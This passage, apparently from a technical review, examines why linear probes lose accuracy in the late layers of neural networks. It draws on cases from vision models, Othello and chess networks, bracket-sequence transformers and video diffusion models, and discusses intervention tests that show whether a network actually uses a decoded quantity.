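| Thorat and colleagues | Location, orientation and scale rise over time | Linear probe, averaged over layers | Yes | 20 |
| Islam and colleagues | Position in the frame rises | One convolutional layer | No | 1,000 |

Some of the disagreement arises because some studies measure single units and others measure whole populations. Jaffe and colleagues compared the two directly and found a much smaller fall for whole layers, so the decline of contrast in VGG-16's single units need not conflict with the reported rises. But Hermann and Lampinen still found a fall using linear probes on whole layers.

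Whether a study finds a late decline also depends on how deep its measurements go. Hermann and Lampinen would have missed the decline in AlexNet's fully connected layers if they had stopped at the convolutional ones. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, shifted pictures of objects sideways and found a similarly abrupt change in single units. In the output layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, the units' preferred positions were much closer together, relative to how broadly each unit responded, than in inferotemporal cortex (IT). One layer earlier in AlexNet, and two layers earlier in VGG-16, the spread was similar to IT's. Measurements that stopped too early could reconcile the results of Islam and colleagues with a late fall, but not those of Hong and colleagues, whose network did best at its top hidden layer.

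Simpler images can reverse the result, at least in the brain. When Hong and colleagues replaced their objects with striped patches on a plain grey background, position and orientation could be read more accurately from the V1 model than from V4 or IT. They had found the opposite with objects on photographs. The test changed both the objects and the backgrounds, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Simpler images might also turn a rise into a fall across the layers of a trained network, but that is a conjecture.

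A likely reason for the reversal is that simple images make position explicit in the input. On a black background, a weighted sum of the pixels gives the position of a single bright spot, so later layers can't improve on a linear probe of the pixels. On a photograph, the network first has to find the object. The same reasoning would explain why probe accuracy for contrast, which is easy to compute from a small patch, declines from an early layer of VGG-16. But it predicts only whether accuracy can rise, not whether it will fall afterwards. In V-JEPA 2, for example, accuracy for the direction of motion had room to rise but still fell near the output.

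The number of classes is the least certain of these explanations. Training on more classes shortens or weakens the tunnel in most image classifiers, so a network trained on ImageNet might keep position and pose information that one trained on ten classes would lose. However, the tunnel experiments didn't probe for position or pose. Location stayed readable in the networks of Thorat and colleagues, which were trained on only 20 classes, while single units in VGG-16 lost contrast information despite training on 1,000. The variety of possible outputs may matter more than the number of classes, which would fit the vision-language model whose depth signal peaks at the last layer.

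One could test this directly by training one architecture on the same objects with and without clutter, and with few or many classes, then probing every layer for position and pose.

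## Did the network use the quantity that the probe lost?

The researcher chooses the variable that a linear probe predicts, and the network may compute a slightly different one. The probe's accuracy can then fall in the late layers even if a linear probe could still decode the network's own variable at the last layer. Even when the probe predicts the variable the network computes, only experiments that change the representation can show whether the network uses it.

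### The network's variable and the researcher's

A transformer that plays Othello shows how much the choice of quantity to probe can matter. It linearly encodes whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than the piece's colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe's accuracy for colour never exceeded 75.0% and fell to 74.4% at the last layer, while accuracy for the owner rose from 90.9% to 99.5%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures. A researcher who probed only for colour would conclude that the network tracks the board poorly, and slightly worse near the output.

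Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses information about who owns each piece. They pushed its activations along the probe's directions to change a piece's owner, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the push.

In Othello the right variable is easy to guess, because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. But Jin and Rinard (2024) point out in *Latent Causal Probing* that, in general, several sets of latent variables can explain the same training data equally well. They propose also probing for an alternative variable that is at least as easy to read, and counting only how much better the probe does on the original variable as evidence that the network learned it.

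### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Its network passes a position through 20 layers, then outputs probabilities for the next move and an expected result. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed every layer at many stages of training for concepts that human players use. They took many of these from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with handwritten formulas for features such as king safety and threats. Stockfish's material score combines the sum of piece values with adjustments that depend on the position.

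Each layer outputs 16,384 numbers. For a continuous concept c, the probe minimises

average of (c − w·h − b)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

over 100,000 positions from human games, with b a constant. (The probe also penalises b slightly.) Unlike the ridge penalty, this one sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse. McGrath and colleagues chose λ for each probe from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01, using held-out positions.

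In the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), probe accuracy for many concepts rose with depth and then levelled off, typically after about layer 10. In well-trained networks, however, R² for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance scores peaked at an early layer and dropped sharply in later ones. The drop for material appeared only after about 100,000 training steps, so depth alone can't have caused it.

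McGrath and colleagues also probed for a plain count of pieces. They could read each side's count at every layer, including the input, in both trained and untrained networks. They could read the difference between the two counts only after training, and more accurately in deeper layers.

They take the drop as evidence that AlphaZero values material differently from Stockfish, as earlier studies of its play had suggested. But they also write that the network may use such scores in further computation and then discard them, or encode them nonlinearly. They thus apply both the first and third views to the same curves.

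### Does AlphaZero value material differently?

The piece counts offer some support for the idea that the network values material differently from Stockfish. The late layers clearly represent which side has more pieces, so the drop must come from the rest of Stockfish's formula. But if the network keeps its own material score, that score would have to differ greatly from Stockfish's to cause a large drop. Suppose Stockfish's material score is p + q, where p is the value of the pieces, q is an adjustment for the position, and the two are independent with equal variance. An early layer that represents p and q separately gives an R² of 1. If a late layer represents only p + q/2, R² is still 0.9, and if it represents only p, R² is 0.5. After ten layers, a probe could still predict Stockfish's overall score, which includes material, with an R² above 0.75.

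The sparsity penalty could also produce a drop. Suppose a concept with variance 1 is the sum of k equal, independent contributions, each held by a separate unit with standard deviation a. Minimising the objective above gives

R² = 1 − kλ²/(4a²)

or zero if the formula is negative. With λ = 0.003, a concept spread over all 16,384 units has an R² of 0.96 if a is 1, but only 0.41 if a is 0.25. A probe without a penalty would score 1 in both cases. If AlphaZero's later layers spread the material score over more units, or encode it at a smaller scale, the sparse probe could lose it even though a linear readout exists. Something similar happens in V-JEPA 2, where the direction of motion takes up more dimensions near the output.

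McGrath and colleagues found signs that the penalty affects their results. A linear probe that can read each side's piece count exactly could also read the difference, by subtracting one set of weights from the other. But their probes couldn't do this before the network was trained. They conclude that the penalty lets a probe use only a limited part of each layer. They also suspect that it lowers the scores for threats in general, since probes read some specific threats well, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

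The drop alone is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero values material differently. A better test would be to fit new piece values and adjustments to the late layers, then check whether they predict those layers better than Stockfish's do on new positions. Refitting the original probes with a ridge penalty would show how much of the drop comes from sparsity.

### Human concepts in a chess transformer

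In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a similar fall in an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, using positions that experts had labelled. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. They conclude more broadly that the network's representations become "increasingly alien" as they become better at choosing moves.

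The probe accuracies don't show whether the network used the theme of the position. The network receives a position and a move, and its last layers have to evaluate that move. The theme could guide the evaluation and then fade, as the first view proposes, just as a person who has thought about controlling the centre ends up with only a move.

The probe results can't rule out that the late layers still encode the quantity in a different form either. Lomasov and colleagues tried a small neural network that read all the tokens of a layer together, but its accuracy on standard chess was about 19 to 21 points below that of their best linear probe. This more flexible probe probably did worse because it had too few examples, since the standard set contains only 1,500 positions. With so little data, unrelated content in the late layers could also greatly reduce a linear probe's accuracy. The main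 comparison includes neither an untrained network nor an intervention.

Results from other game-playing networks suggest that late layers can depend heavily on concepts that people recognise. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined Leela Chess Zero, which learns much as AlphaZero does. They cancelled the contributions of all the layers after a chosen one to see which moves the network would favour at that depth. Its Elo rating rose from 1117 after layer 11 to 2268 at the output. Over the late layers, the moves it favoured shifted from attacking towards keeping its own king safe and reducing the opponent's threats, as measured by Stockfish's formulas.

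Sandmann and colleagues confirmed the effect of this caution by intervening. They collected puzzles that some middle layer solved but the full network got wrong, usually because it rejected a sacrifice or another forcing move. When they reduced the influence of the opponent's threats at layer 13, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This is a different network, and they measured its choice of moves rather than probe accuracy, but its play became stronger across the late layers while moving towards a familiar human preference.

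*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) found that when AlphaZero plays the board game Hex, its middle layers best encode concepts for long-term planning, while its final layers best encode concepts for short-term play at the end of the game. Human concepts therefore don't all fade at the same layer, and those most closely tied to the next move may persist into the latest layers.

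### Testing use by changing the representation

Suppose a probe reads a quantity along a direction u of length 1. Researchers can remove that direction from the representation h by computing

h′ = h − (u·h)u

and running the remaining layers on h′. If the output gets worse, the later layers may have needed the quantity. Researchers can also change the quantity by adding a multiple of u, and check whether the output changes to match. A third method, activation patching, copies part of the representation from a run on a different input.

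In the oscillation example, the last two samples were 0.5 and 1, and 2cos(ω) was 1, so the next value was 0.5. If a network uses 2cos(ω), overwriting it with 0.5 should change the prediction to 0. Overwriting it after the network has computed the prediction should not affect the prediction.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed the removal test in *Amnesic Probing* and applied it to the language model BERT. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property didn't correlate with how much BERT used that property to predict words.

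A removal test can fail to detect that a network uses a quantity, because the same information may also lie along directions that were not removed. When Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction of motion in V-JEPA 2 along a single probe direction, the decoded motion stayed more than 80 degrees from the target. Changing all the directions they had found brought it within half a degree. They measured the result with a probe rather than V-JEPA 2's own predictions, so the experiment shows how widely the information is spread, but not whether the network uses it.

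Removal can also do damage unrelated to the quantity. McGrath and colleagues warn that an edit may push the activations far from any that occur on real inputs. Researchers therefore compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions.

The probe may also rely on different features than the network does. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026), a probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct predicts whether a statement is true. Deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

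### Comparing when a quantity is readable with when it matters

An intervention at one layer can only reveal use in later layers. Repeating it at every layer gives a second curve, which shows how long the quantity continues to matter. Comparing this with the probe's curve helps to separate the explanations:

| Where probe accuracy falls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| After the last layer where changing the quantity affects the output | The network has finished with the quantity |
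| Before that layer | The quantity has changed form or moved to another token |
| Anywhere, if changing the quantity never affects the output | The quantity is a by-product |

Suppose changing ω at any layer up to layer 8 affects the prediction, and a probe can no longer recover ω from layer 9 onward. The first view predicts this pattern, although general compression could begin at the same depth by coincidence. If the probe instead fails from layer 6 onward, the information must still be present there, because changing ω at layers 7 and 8 still affects the prediction.

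To detect this second case, researchers need an intervention that doesn't depend on the failed probe. They have to copy only part of the layer from a run on a different wave, such as one token or a small set of directions, and find the part that carries ω. Copying the whole layer doesn't work, because it will produce the other wave's prediction at any depth.

The third case, in which the intervention has no effect at any layer, requires the strongest evidence, because the intervention could have missed other copies of the quantity. If researchers can rule that out, the quantity was probably a side effect of some other computation, and the fall in probe accuracy doesn't need to be explained by how the network used the quantity.

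### Brackets and object counts

In a balanced string such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next bracket. They then probed for depth (the number of open brackets) and distance (how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure).

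In four harder versions of the task, the R² for depth was between 0.71 and 0.89, but removing the depth direction didn't lower accuracy. Distance was much harder to read, with an R² below zero in the basic version, although the probe's predictions correlated weakly with the true values. Removing eight directions aligned with the distance probe lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. But when Sharma and colleagues stopped the second layer from attending to the matching opening bracket in the harder versions, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by about 97 points. Blocking a random link lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

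Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't need depth and distance for its predictions, even though probes can decode them. But they probe the final layer, after attention has found the matching bracket, so removing a direction there tests only whether the output step uses that direction.

Another of their experiments suggests that the network uses the information earlier. They removed the probe's directions from the vectors that the second layer uses to decide where to attend, and the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They report no comparison with random directions for this test, so some of the drop may be general damage. If the result holds up, the network uses the information to direct attention and then leaves it in the final layer, where a probe can still read it, much as the hidden grammar symbol in Parley's transformers stayed readable after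 it was no longer useful.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found the opposite order in an image transformer that counts objects. They copied the activations of one object's token from a picture with two objects into a picture with one. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two, although a probe could read the count only poorly from such tokens. By the final layers, the probe's accuracy was above 90%, but copying the token no longer had an effect.

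A probe on the object tokens would therefore be misleading about where those tokens matter. However, the experiment copied everything in the token, so the middle layers may have passed on information used to compute the count rather than the count itself. With three or more objects, copying often moved the answer toward the correct number without reaching it.

A quantity can stop mattering in one place because the network has moved it, as happens in Leela Chess Zero's look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues patched one square of the board at a time. Patching the square where the player's second move would land (the third move, counting the opponent's reply) had a large effect in the middle and late layers, but the effect faded after layer 11. An attention head in layer 12 passes information from this square to the one where the player's first move lands. A probe that read only the second move's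 square could therefore lose accuracy while the network was still using the planned move.

### Physics in video generators

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared readability and intervention effects across the full depth of three video diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise. Linear probes best distinguished physically possible clips from impossible ones at block 22 of 30 in WAN, block 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and block 17 of 28 in LTX.

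To find out which blocks mattered, Esmati and colleagues added random noise to one block's output throughout the generation of a video, then measured how much the video's plausibility fell according to their probes. The effect was largest in roughly the first nine blocks of WAN and the first few of CogVideoX. In LTX, it was large in the early and late blocks and smaller in the middle ones. They infer that the models establish physical structure early, but that probes can read it best only later.

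The intervention cannot establish this because it disturbs everything in a block's output, not just the information about physics. Noise added to an early block also passes through more of the network, so it could do more damage even if that block held no physical information. The probes themselves score the videos, so a clip could count as physically implausible only because the noise distorted the picture.

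A more specific test would be to remove only the directions that encode plausibility, one block at a time, measure the motion in the generated videos directly, and compare the effect with that of removing random directions. In WAN, if the removal affected motion up to about block 22 but not after, the later decline in readability would fit the first view. If the removal had no effect in the last blocks but patching other directions there still changed the motion, the information would more likely have changed form.
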